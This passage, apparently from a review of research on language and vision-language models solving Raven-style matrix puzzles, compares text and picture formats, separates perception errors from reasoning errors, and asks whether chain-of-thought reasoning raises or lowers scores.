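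Yang and colleagues also suggest that a model may lack real fluid intelligence if its score falls as a puzzle gets more complex. This standard is too strict. People also make more errors on matrices with more rules, and we don't conclude that they lack fluid intelligence. A model that fails on a puzzle with 20 steps may have found the right rule but lost track of which step it was on.

Changes that keep a puzzle equally complex are more informative. DRE-Bench varies the direction in which an object moves, and moving it left should be about as hard as moving it down by the same distance. Claude 3.7 got 82% right for upward moves and 95% for downward ones, but only 48% for left and 44% for right. One possible reason is that a model receives the grid as lines of text. An object that moves down keeps the same pattern on each of its lines, while one that moves sideways changes every line it touches.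 But o1-mini did better on sideways moves, with more than 50% for left and right, compared with 15% for up and 34% for down. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 85% and 95% in all four directions, which is closer to what we would expect from a solver that had learned the rule.

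## How well do models solve matrices shown as pictures?

In 2024, most vision-language models did no better than chance on picture matrices. By 2026, the best model in one large test solved 80% to 85% of them, nearly as many as people did, while two other leading models solved 46% and 60%. Low scores are hard to interpret because a model may fail by misreading the shapes, missing the rule, or both.

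### The first results

Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested 24 models on picture puzzles. They used 3,500 puzzles from the RAVEN dataset, 175 from the Chinese civil service exam, and IQ50, a set of 50 puzzles from the internet with six answer options each. None of the 22 open models beat guessing on all three sets. The best score on each set was within two points of the score from always choosing the same option number, so even the better scores may reflect a tendency to pick one number.

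The other two models were GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision. Graduate students marked both the reasoning and the choice in the models' answers to IQ50. GPT-4V chose the right option 36% of the time, but both its choice and its reasoning were right in only 26% of cases. In another 16%, it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option.

A simple method did better than GPT-4V on IQ50. It uses CLIP, an image-recognition network, to turn each drawing into a list of numbers. For a two-by-two grid, it takes the numbers for the top-right cell, subtracts those for the top-left, adds those for the bottom-left, and picks the option closest to the result. It got 48% right without stating any rule, so many IQ50 puzzles seem to need little more than a comparison of pictures, like the easier Raven items that image-based programs could solve. The same method scored below chance on the RAVEN puzzles.

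Cao, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *What is the Visual Cognition Gap between Humans and Multimodal LLMs?*, used a better set of puzzles, MaRs-VQA, which has 1,440 matrices that psychologists designed for testing adolescents and adults. GPT-4o, the best model they tested with separate pictures of the options, solved 30.2% of a sample of 480. Guessing would give 25%, and people in an earlier study scored 69.2%. On RAVEN puzzles, which have eight options, GPT-4o scored 19.2% and people scored 84.4%.

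The two teams described the models' mistakes differently. Cao and colleagues show a very simple puzzle on which, by their account, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus recognized the basic shapes but failed to reason about them. Ahrabian and colleagues also found that models generally recognized the shapes, but that they often described details that weren't there, such as rotations and shadows. A nonexistent rotation can lead a model to a rule about rotation, so an apparent reasoning error can start as an error in perception.

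### Newer models

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 puzzles with four options each. The puzzles fall into five categories: matrices, sequences, odd one out, rotated figures and three-dimensional shapes. Each category has abstract puzzles, made of geometric shapes, and puzzles that show real objects and scenes. Twenty people also answered a sample of 300 puzzles.

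The table shows results for the matrices separately from the average of all five categories. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much GPT-5.6 Sol reasons before it answers.

| Solver | Abstract matrices | All abstract puzzles | Matrices with real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.3% | 90.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 85.1% | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 80.1% | 70.9% | 80.1% |
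| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.3% | 41.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.1% | 47.0% | 86.3% |
| Average of 17 older or smaller models | 28.9% | 26.8% | 46.0% |

Every model scored below people on average, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues stress, but the gap nearly disappears on abstract matrices. GPT-5.6 Sol got 85.1% of 141 puzzles right at medium effort. The human average comes from 60 answers to 30 of those puzzles, so people's true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 94%. Sol was weakest on the three-dimensional puzzles, where it scored 50% or less.

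The test conditions probably held some models back. The researchers shrank every image to at most 250,000 pixels, or about 500 by 500. They let GPT-5.6 Sol write up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle, but their script limited the other commercial models to 1,024. A model that reasons at length could reach the lower limit before it answers, so part of Sol's lead may come from its higher limit. The researchers also ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, so the average for older models is a poor guide to their best performance.

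The token limit can't easily explain everything, because Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well on matrices with real objects. Claude scored 40 points higher on these than on abstract matrices. Photographs may be easier for a model to read, since its training pictures probably include far more frogs and teacups than grids of small circles. But the two sets use different underlying puzzles, and people also found the real-object ones easier.

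Real objects also let solvers use what they already know. One of the sequence puzzles shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the right answer is an adult frog. Someone who has learned about frogs can answer at once, so the puzzle is closer to a test of crystallized intelligence. If many of the matrices are like this, the lower scores on abstract puzzles are the better guide to fluid reasoning.

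Developers have released stronger models since this test, and none of these studies includes them. Current scores on picture matrices are probably higher.

### Are text and picture matrices the same test?

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models matrices as both pictures and text, as part of a set of three psychological tests called NeuroCognition. The 140 picture puzzles came from the original RAVEN dataset, with 20 from each of its seven layouts. Each model saw the grid and its eight options in a single image. The 200 text puzzles were the character-string puzzles that people had found hard.

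The table compares the two formats for solvers who chose from eight options. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast had reasoning switched off.

| Solver | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 27.9% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.1% | 56.0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 69.0% |

The human score for pictures comes from the 2019 study that introduced RAVEN. Haznitrama and colleagues report it as 81.4%, but Cao and colleagues report 84.4% for the same study.

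The other seven models scored between 10% and 49% on pictures. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, scored highest, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%. These scores are poor, given that a network trained on the answer options alone had reached 94% on the same dataset. But the language models had no such training, and a model has to read the options accurately before it can exploit them.

Layout also affected people and models differently. People in the 2019 study did best by far when each cell held a single figure, getting about 95% right. The ten models averaged 29% on that layout, about the same as on the two grid layouts, where a cell can hold up to four or nine figures. They did worst, at 17%, on the layout with a left and a right figure, which people had found easier than the grids. Twenty puzzles per layout is a small sample for any one model, but the averages suggest that crowded cells were not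 the models' main problem.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models' difficulty with pictures is "a property of the model rather than the task itself", because people showed the opposite pattern. This conclusion depends on their premise that both versions measure the same ability.

The premise is doubtful because the text puzzles differed from the picture puzzles in their rules as well as their format. One text rule, for instance, was that every string in a row starts with a digit, and another was that every string lists its characters in alphabetical order. People rarely look at strings this way, and the nine people who took the text version rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. Their low scores may be due more to the strange rules than to the text format. A model's higher text scores could likewise come from having trained on a lot of material about sorting and checking strings,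 in which case the text version depends more on learned skill than the picture version does.

Haznitrama and colleagues partly concede the point in their limitations. They write that psychologists standardize a test on one population and must validate it again for a new one, including by checking measurement invariance. They assumed their tests would carry over to models and did not check.

The other two tests offer a cleaner comparison because the task stays the same when the format changes. In the Spatial Working Memory test, the solver opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening boxes that can't contain a token. The models could see a record of their earlier moves. These are scores out of 1 on the hard version.

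| Solver | Text | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the record of moves | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

GPT-5 played the game perfectly in text but much worse from a picture, so it had the strategy but couldn't apply it reliably to what it saw. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's guesses in the picture version were places with no box. This is strong evidence that pictures themselves cause models trouble. Some of the trouble may come from the answer format, though, because models answer with a box number in the text version and a pair of grid coordinates in the picture version.

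The loss also depends on the picture. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver matches cards by colour, shape or number, following a hidden rule that changes without warning. Its pictures show five cards with a few clear symbols. GPT-5 did almost as well with these pictures (0.79) as with text (0.82), but Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.83 with text to 0.08 with pictures. So some language models can reason about pictures when the pictures are simple.

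Researchers could make an equally clean comparison for matrices by giving a model the same puzzles in both formats. They could use the RAVEN dataset, which includes a record of every cell. Hu and colleagues have already turned these records into numbers for GPT-3.

### Separating perception from reasoning

Ahrabian and colleagues tried something close to this with IQ50. A person wrote a full description of each puzzle, and the models worked from that instead of the picture. GPT-4V then did well, Gemini Pro Vision came a distant second, and the open models still did badly. So GPT-4V's main problem with these puzzles was probably perception, whereas the open models also struggled with the reasoning.

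Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a different method, called describe-then-solve. In a single response, the model describes the picture as if to someone who can't see it, then reasons, then answers. A second model, GPT-5.2, compares the description with a human-checked reference that lists what is in each cell and option but doesn't mention the rule.

Write D for a correct description and A for a correct answer. The share of correct answers then splits into two parts:

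P(A) = P(D) × P(A | D) + P(not D) × P(A | not D)

P(A | D) is the share of correct answers among the puzzles the model described correctly, and P(A | not D) is the share among those it described wrongly. Claude Opus 5's overall share of correct answers is 0.856 × 0.911 + 0.144 × 0.900 = 0.909. The researchers hoped that P(A | D) would show how well a model reasons once it has seen the picture properly.

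They ran the test on 209 puzzles and report the first three columns of this table. The last column follows from their counts.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct descriptions | Correct answers after a correct description | Correct answers after a wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral-7B) | 26.8% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7% | 62.2% | 69.2% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.3% | 90.7% | 12.5% |
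| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 85.6% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.0% | 84.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% |

The three strongest models missed about 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that seeing a puzzle accurately isn't enough to solve it.

The last column makes that less certain for the two newest models. When LLaVA, Qwen or GPT-4o described a puzzle wrongly, it did no better than guessing, as we would expect if the answer depended on the description. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did as well when their descriptions were wrong as when they were right. For example, Claude described 12 of the 98 matrices wrongly and solved all 12.

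One likely reason is that these two models can reason before they write anything visible. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that the models may therefore not have based their answers on their descriptions. Another possible reason is that GPT-5.2 mislabelled some descriptions. People who checked its labels disagreed with it on 13 of Claude's descriptions and 17 of Sol's, which is a lot when each model had only about 30 wrong descriptions. GPT-5.2 also allowed small omissions and was told not to consider whether a description contained enough detail to solve the puzzle, so a description could pass even if the model had missed a detail it needed.

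Another limitation is that all 209 puzzles show real objects, because the researchers needed puzzles they could describe fully in words. GPT-4o solved 87.8% of the matrices in this group but only 29.8% of the abstract matrices in the main test. The method is therefore least informative about the abstract puzzles, where low scores most need explaining.

The researchers also gave three of the models the correct description along with the picture. Accuracy on matrices rose from 21% to 37% for LLaVA, from 59% to 69% for Qwen, and from 88% to 90% for GPT-4o. LLaVA still failed most of the puzzles, so it must have had difficulties beyond seeing them, though one of these may have been reading a long description.

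For abstract shapes, the best evidence comes from a related kind of puzzle, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) found that a vision-language model did significantly better when it first described the images in writing, as a separate step, than when it solved the puzzle directly from the images. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. That percentage depends on whether the written reasoning accurately shows what went wrong, and it may not carry over to matrices, but it suggests that perception is a large part of the problem with abstract pictures.

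### What the errors look like

Haznitrama and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes on matrices into three types, though they don't say how common each one was.

- The model invents features that aren't there, or misreads the ones that are.
- It overlooks a simple local rule, such as XOR, and proposes something grander, such as a symmetry across the whole grid.
- When it has to write a text answer, it finds the right attributes but produces a string that breaks the actual rule.

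They count the first type as a failure to take in the puzzle and the other two as failures of reasoning. The types can be hard to tell apart in practice. In their example of the third type, the missing string needed five lower-case vowels and four capital letters. GPT-5 wrote "aeiOuEsTH", which has four capitals but only four lower-case vowels. GPT-5's output had called for six vowels, and the string has six if the capitals count. So GPT-5 seems to have correctly applied a slightly wrong rule, rather than misapplied the right one.

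Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 tools for cropping, enlarging and rotating images and for running code, which raised its score on abstract matrices from 35.5% to 46.8%. On one puzzle it still got wrong, a grid of black and white circles, both its perception and its reasoning failed. A circle that was black in both of the first two columns disappeared in the third, much like an XOR rule. Over almost six minutes, o3 cropped the image 13 times and ran a circle-detecting program eight times with different settings. It noticed that the patterns of circles got larger from row to row, but it miscounted the circles in some cells and never found the rule.

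o3 might not have found the rule even if it had counted correctly. But nobody could find it reliably from the wrong counts, so this failure is weak evidence about o3's reasoning.

### What a low picture score can tell us

Small errors in perception can add up to a low score. Suppose each cell holds one figure, and the solver has to read its shape, size and shade. The eight visible cells then require 24 readings. If a model gets each one right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will read the whole grid correctly only 48% of the time (0.97²⁴), and it still has to read the options. A good solver could sometimes notice that one reading spoils an otherwise regular pattern and correct it, which would reduce the loss, but a model that reasoned perfectly could still miss a large share of the puzzles.

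People rarely have trouble seeing the figures, and if Carpenter and colleagues are right, strong and weak solvers don't differ much in this ability. Differences in people's scores therefore probably have a lot to do with reasoning, while differences in models' scores may have more to do with how well each model reads small shapes. A ranking of models by their picture scores could largely reflect their vision.

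A low score on picture matrices shows that the model can't do the task as people do it, which matters to anyone who wants to use it on diagrams. To learn about its reasoning, we also need its score on the same puzzles in words or numbers. If that score is high, most of the model's errors came from misreading the pictures. If it is also low, the model may reason badly or may just handle long descriptions poorly.

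A high picture score is more informative, provided that the model hadn't practised on similar puzzles, because it had to both see the puzzle and find the rule. In *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?*, Sule, Ince and colleagues (2026) trained small vision-language models on solved picture puzzles, and the best mixture of training puzzles raised accuracy from 24.7% to 48.8%. They see this as proof that models can learn logical deduction. But half of the test puzzles came from the same two collections as the training puzzles, so the models may instead have learned patterns specific to those collections, as the older image networks did. They also found that models sometimes reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and that the untrained models often reasoned more consistently than the trained ones.

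## Does reasoning step by step improve the scores?

Asking a language model to reason in writing before it answers has mostly lowered its score on text matrices. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Curse of CoT* that all 16 models in their main experiment did worse on RAVEN puzzles when they reasoned first, and the average score fell by more than half. None of the 16 had been trained to reason at length. Models with that training have done much better on some matrices, but it is hard to say how much of their success comes from the reasoning itself.

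### What a chain of thought does

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. To answer directly, it has to find the puzzle's rules and apply them within the calculation for the first few tokens. A chain of thought lets it spread this work over more tokens, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it works from next.

In the puzzle whose answer was three squares, a model might write that the number of figures goes up by one along each row, so the missing cell holds three, and then that each row has one circle, one square and one triangle, so the missing shape is a square. By the time it answers, it has written down both results and only has to combine them. People have to keep track of such results in their heads, which is a large part of goal management. But mistakes stay on the page too, so if the model writes early on that the shapes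 follow a progression, it may base the rest of its reasoning on that error.

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues got language models to produce a chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. But Wei and colleagues reported the same year that chains of thought helped only models with about 100 billion parameters and hurt most of those with fewer than 10 billion (cited in Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026, *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*).

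Developers can also train a model to reason. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and adjusts the model to make similar ones more likely. Models like this write long reasoning without a special prompt, and can propose a rule, test it and replace it. Many have a setting for how much they reason. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers now reason by default, and users can't switch the reasoning off.

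### Early results with GPT-4

Gendron and colleagues tested step-by-step prompting on the text version of RAVEN that GPT-4 had done fairly poorly on. They concluded that it did not improve scores overall, although individual scores changed quite a lot.

| Model and format | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, options in sentences | 69.7% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4, options in symbols | 53.5% | 51.7% |
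| GPT-4, no options, sentences | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4, no options, symbols | 33.0% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, options in sentences | 27.6% | 25.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, options in symbols | 31.5% | 14.4% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no options, sentences | 22.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no options, symbols | 16.1% | 21.1% |

With step-by-step prompting, every score with answer options fell, while three of the four without options rose. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than half its score in one format and gained a third in another. Changes that large are hard to reconcile with Gendron and colleagues' interpretation that the prompt has little effect on the quality of the answers.

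The flaw in RAVEN's answer options might explain part of this pattern. A model that answers at once might pick the most typical option without finding any rule, while one that works through the grid would rely on its own reasoning, which may be less accurate than this shortcut. Repeating the comparison on I-RAVEN would test this guess.

### Sixteen models and nine tasks

Zheng and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They collected 8,594 problems in nine sets. In each problem, the solver sees examples that follow a rule and has to apply it to a new case. The sets include small coloured grids, lists of numbers and made-up languages. For RAVEN they used the text puzzles of Hu and colleagues, with the first two rows as the examples. The model had to write the missing cell without seeing any answer options.

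Zheng and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for the answer "without any explanation" with one that asked the model to reason first. Direct answers scored an average of 5.10 percentage points higher across the nine tasks. They also tried two more elaborate prompts. ReAct, in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations, scored 8.02 points below direct answers. Tree of Thought, in which the model imagines three experts who compare their steps and drop out when they realize they are wrong, scored 9.64 points below. Both methods normally use more than one prompt, so this was a weak test of them.

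RAVEN had the largest average fall of the nine tasks. These are some of the scores.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Imagined experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.3% | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.4% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.1% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16.6% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
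| Average of all 16 models | 17.3% | 7.4% | 2.8% |

Results on the other tasks were less one-sided. On SALT, where the model translates English sentences into an artificial language, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 52.8% to 45.8% with a chain of thought, but Llama 3.1 405B's rose slightly, from 57.9% to 59.7%.

All the RAVEN scores are low, even for direct answers. GPT-3, a much older model, had scored over 50% on every layout of these puzzles, but a program had picked the answer option that was most probable under the model. Writing out a whole cell exactly is harder and leaves more room for formatting errors. After several hundred tokens of discussion, a model might describe the right cell in words instead of using the grid's notation. Gemma's fall from 16.6% to 1.1% is so steep that formatting errors are a plausible cause, though the reasoning may simply have been bad. Reading a sample of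 the wrong answers would show which explanation is right.

### Why might reasoning lower a score?

Zheng and colleagues thought one cause might be the distance between the examples and the answer. When the model answers directly, the new case comes right after the examples, so the model can continue the pattern. A chain of thought puts hundreds of tokens between the examples and the answer.

To test this, they had six models write meaningless filler before answering. The models either recited between one and eight Shakespeare sonnets or counted down to one from a number between 50 and 400. Scores generally fell as the filler got longer, so distance alone seems to do harm. But on two of the tasks, models scored higher after filler than after a chain of thought, even when the filler was longer.

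In a second experiment, the researchers removed the final answer from each model's chain of thought and put the rest before the examples and the new case. The model then answered directly. Scores were well above those for an ordinary chain of thought but below those for direct answers with no reasoning. The remaining gap suggests that the content of the reasoning misled the models, although reading comments on the examples before the examples themselves could also have confused them.

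To find out what was wrong with the reasoning, Zheng and colleagues separated finding a rule from applying it, and tested each in its own prompt on two tasks, List Function and MiniSCAN. Models were consistently worse at finding rules than at applying rules they were given.

The models also sometimes gave the right answer after stating the wrong rule. In one list puzzle, the correct rule was to keep everything after the first zero, so the list 18, 91, 89, 21, 0, 53, 40, 93 should become 53, 40, 93. Llama 3.1 405B wrote that the rule depended on whether each number was greater than the next, and wrote a program to match. The program returns 89, 21, 53, 40, but the model answered 53, 40, 93.

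On MiniSCAN, which uses a made-up language, models often seem to have reached the right answer without finding and applying the rule. They found and applied the rule in only 5.32% of cases, but gave the right answer after a chain of thought in 16.65%. On List Function the two figures were close.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought combines the explicit reasoning that the model writes down with an implicit completion of the pattern, much like the one behind a direct answer. When a chain of thought led to the right answer, they checked whether the model had stated the right rule and whether its direct answer was also right. Cases where only the direct answer was right were 7.5 times as common as cases where only the stated rule was right on List Function, and 3.6 times as common on MiniSCAN. On this account, a chain of thought hurts performance because the explicit reasoning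 is weak and interferes with the stronger implicit process.

The ratios support that account but don't establish it. A model that gets a problem right when answering directly can solve it without writing out its reasoning, but the same hidden process may not have produced its answer after reasoning. A model might also find the right rule and state it badly. Still, Gendron and colleagues found something similar in 2023. On list puzzles, most of the models they tested did worse when they had to write the rule as a program than when they gave only the answer. The programs nearly always ran, so faulty syntax wasn't the main problem. Ariel and colleagues also list a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which chains of thought lowered scores on an artificial grammar task, which also requires learning a pattern from examples.

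None of the experiments on finding and applying rules used matrices. The account still fits GPT-3's high score on RAVEN's three-by-three layout when it was given only the last row, so something like pattern completion must contribute to matrix scores too. But on the layouts with two separate figures, GPT-3 needed the earlier rows, and it used them without writing anything down. Implicit completion can therefore involve more than copying a neighbouring cell, and a model might represent a rule well enough to use it without being able to state it.

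### Models trained to reason at length

Zheng and colleagues gave the RAVEN puzzles to three models trained to reason. DeepSeek's R1 scored 27.6%, OpenAI's o1-mini 15.3% and QwQ-32B 8.8%. R1's score was slightly higher than any of the 16 models' scores with direct answers, and three times DeepSeek-V3's score with a prompted chain of thought. Training seems to have removed most of the harm from step-by-step reasoning, at least for R1.

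Zheng and colleagues stress that reasoning step by step is expensive, because over three tasks the reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens as models that answered directly. That expense has no bearing on whether R1 can work out the rules, just as a person's slowness wouldn't mean they couldn't work them out.

R1's score also depended greatly on the test. It got about 80% right on Camposampiero and colleagues' I-RAVEN puzzles, and the gap between the two scores is far larger than any effect of reasoning that Zheng and colleagues found. o3-mini also easily beat GPT-4 on those I-RAVEN puzzles, but reasoning may not explain its advantage, because the two models differ in many other ways.

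Comparing a model with itself at different reasoning settings avoids that problem. On letter strings with a shuffled alphabet, GPT-5.4 scored about ten points higher at a high setting than at its lowest. The evidence is weaker for picture puzzles. With extra reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher across all the abstract puzzles but five points lower on the matrices.

### Switching reasoning off

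Haznitrama and colleagues made the most direct comparison on matrices, testing four models from their NeuroCognition tests with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning off raised the models' scores when they chose from eight options on text matrices (p = .021, so a difference this large would be unlikely if reasoning had no effect). When the models had to write the missing string or choose an answer to a picture matrix, some scored higher without reasoning and others lower, with no clear average effect (p = .83 and p = .173, respectively).

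Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that the wrong options confuse a model that reasons for a long time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo also scored lower when they reasoned about a list of options. But the sample of four models is very small, and the p-value of .021 narrowly misses the threshold of about .017 that a common correction for three comparisons would require.

Output limits could also account for some of the gain, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast had reached theirs when they reasoned about matrices. A model that runs out of tokens before it answers gets no credit, however good its reasoning. The prompts may have made this more likely by telling models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens that they could use 30,000 for thinking, and by asking for an explanation in the reply even from models that had already reasoned in their built-in mode.

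Token limits probably don't explain everything. The models answered the same text puzzles in both formats, so if running out of tokens were the whole problem, switching reasoning off should have improved written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. But a model may use more tokens when it has options, because it can check each of the eight against every rule it is considering. Counting the unfinished replies in each format would show how much they affect the scores. Running out of tokens is a real weakness, but a different one from finishing with a wrong answer.

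In another test, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models hints about what patterns to look for. The hints had no significant average effect in any format. By contrast, the pupils who watched a video about the rules of Raven's matrices scored a good deal higher. Perhaps the models had already learned the kinds of rule these puzzles use, but had trouble working out which ones a particular grid followed.

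### Was the direct answer really direct?

To measure how much reasoning helps, researchers must also test the model without it. Ariel and colleagues found that models often don't answer directly when asked to. They tested 29 open models on mathematics, logic and language, along with six larger models and Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. When asked for only the final answer, the 29 models wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in each of two mathematics tests. About two-thirds of those longer replies contained real steps towards the answer.

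Ariel and colleagues compared these *requested* answers with *forced* ones. To force an answer, they wrote its opening characters and let the model add at most 16 tokens. On 398 competition mathematics problems, Qwen4-Max scored 2.7 points higher with a chain of thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones.

A short calculation explains the difference. Let C be the model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers are about as accurate as a chain of thought, and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

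requested accuracy ≈ w × C + (1 − w) × F

and the gain from reasoning, measured against requested answers, is

C − requested accuracy ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the problems it was supposed to answer directly, so in effect it was already reasoning on most of them. The formula therefore predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the observed gain of 2.7.

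The choice of comparison also changed which models seemed to benefit more from reasoning. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more when reasoning was compared with requested answers gained less when it was compared with forced answers. With requested answers, just rewording the sentence that asked for the answer changed how often a model reasoned and how accurate it was.

Ariel and colleagues didn't test matrices, but their distinction applies to the studies that did.

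| Study | How the model gave its direct answer | Could it reason in writing first? |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues | It continued the grid from an opening bracket to the closing one | Hardly |
| Hu and colleagues | It wrote nothing; a program compared the probabilities of the options | No |
| Lewis and Mitchell | The prompt asked for only the answer, and the researchers cut the reply at its first closing bracket | Possibly |
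| Gendron and colleagues | The prompt asked for only a letter or the missing cell | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | The prompt asked for the answer in a fixed format, with no explanation | Yes |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | The prompt asked for only the final answer, with reasoning switched off where possible | Yes |

The two GPT-3 studies effectively forced the model to answer directly, whereas in the three studies that measured the effect of a chain of thought, models were only told to answer directly. Haznitrama and colleagues couldn't switch off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they told it not to reason.

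If reasoning lowers accuracy, C − F is negative, and the formula shrinks the loss just as it would shrink a gain. Any hidden reasoning in the direct answers of Zheng and colleagues would therefore have made the fall on RAVEN look smaller than it was. There was probably little hidden reasoning. Their token counts imply that direct answers averaged about 60 tokens over three tasks, including RAVEN, and the answers themselves would have taken up most of those tokens.

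The formula assumes that a model reasons on a random selection of problems, but Ariel and colleagues found that models were more likely to reason on hard ones. A model that reasons only when it helps could do better than one that always reasons or never does, which would make mandatory reasoning look worse. Forcing a direct answer by starting a model's reply and cutting it short can also change how it answers for reasons unrelated to thinking. The safest course is to report results for both requested and forced direct answers, along with how many of the requested ones were long.

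### What does the score measure when a model reasons first?

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of matrices when it must answer immediately and 80% when it can reason first. One could argue that the higher score reflects its real ability, which the forced answers hide. Tests of fluid intelligence give people time to think before they answer, and the participants who took the text matrices of Haznitrama and colleagues could also take notes.

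But writing out the steps may supply part of the ability. A model that can reread its own notes has much less need to keep a partial solution in memory. Reducing the record-keeping can greatly improve performance, as when a small model overtook GPT-3 after Hu and colleagues split the matrices by attribute. A model that writes a chain of thought does its own record-keeping, so it deserves more credit for the result than it would if a researcher had split the puzzle. It still has an advantage over a person who has to remember the number rule while looking for the shape rule, and this demand on memory accounts for some of the differences in people's scores.

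The advantage could even make the test more useful. The usual worry about Raven's matrices is that they measure working memory as much as the ability to find rules. If written notes remove the demand on memory, the score should depend more on finding rules, which is closer to the definition of fluid intelligence. It would then be a better measure of the model's reasoning, though less suitable for comparing the model with a person.

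Step-by-step reasoning may also change what the puzzles test. If Zheng and colleagues are right, a direct answer mainly tests how well a model completes patterns, while a chain of thought also tests whether it can put a rule into words and follow it. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so two models with the same score under different instructions might have different abilities. Rankings that mix the two kinds of score, as comparisons between older and newer models often do, would then be hard to interpret.

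Thinking aloud can similarly raise people's scores. The blog post *Thinking Aloud Can Make You Smarter* quotes the summary of two experiments by Fox and Charness on a short form of Raven's matrices. In the first, with 30 younger and 31 older adults, thinking aloud raised the older adults' scores by 0.73 standard deviations, or about 11 IQ points. In the second, another 30 older adults (average age 73) gained 0.92 standard deviations. Fox and Charness describe the gain as equivalent to a rise in fluid intelligence of nearly one standard deviation. However, thinking aloud didn't improve scores on their other tasks. If it had raised fluid intelligence, some of those scores should probably have gone up too, depending on what the tasks were. More likely, talking helped people with something specific to the matrices, such as keeping track of rules or not settling for the first plausible answer.

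The summary reports the benefit only for older adults. An instruction that helps only one group changes the gap between the groups' scores without changing anyone's ability, which is the kind of problem that measurement invariance is meant to rule out. Prompted reasoning also affects models unevenly. On RAVEN, it lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by less than four points and Gemma 2 27B's by more than fifteen, so the instruction alone could change how models rank.

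What people say while solving a matrix is also better evidence of their method than a model's chain of thought is of its method. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, for example, what the students said fitted their eye movements. By contrast, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a rule that would have given the wrong list, then wrote the right list. Reading a model's chain of thought can suggest where it went wrong, but the model may not have used a correct rule that it wrote, and writing a wrong rule doesn't prove that it was guessing.

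Whether a model should reason before it answers depends partly on which version of the test is more valid, which evidence can help settle. *Intelligent problem-solvers externalize cognitive operations* describes a version of Raven's Advanced matrices in which people could drag the pieces around on a screen while they worked. In the first study, scores on this version predicted university students' academic achievement better than scores on the ordinary version did, and a later study partly replicated the result. Letting people do some of the work outside their heads seems, if anything, to have made the test more informative. Researchers could run the same comparison on models by giving many of them the same matrices twice, once requiring an immediate answer and once allowing plenty of room to reason, and checking which scores better predict performance on other unfamiliar problems.

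## Do matrix scores relate to models' other abilities as a measure of fluid reasoning should?

Nobody knows yet, because researchers have rarely compared models' matrix scores with their scores on other tests. Large studies have found a strong general factor in language models' test scores, but they didn't include matrix puzzles. The main evidence that matrix scores are related to reasoning on other kinds of new problems comes from only six models.

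### What the scores should look like

If matrix puzzles measure fluid reasoning in models, matrix scores should correlate strongly with scores on other unfamiliar reasoning problems, such as letter series (convergent evidence), and less strongly with scores on knowledge tests, such as vocabulary and history (discriminant evidence).

These invented scores for six models fit the prediction.

| Model | Matrices | Letter series | Vocabulary | History |
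|---|---|---|---|---|
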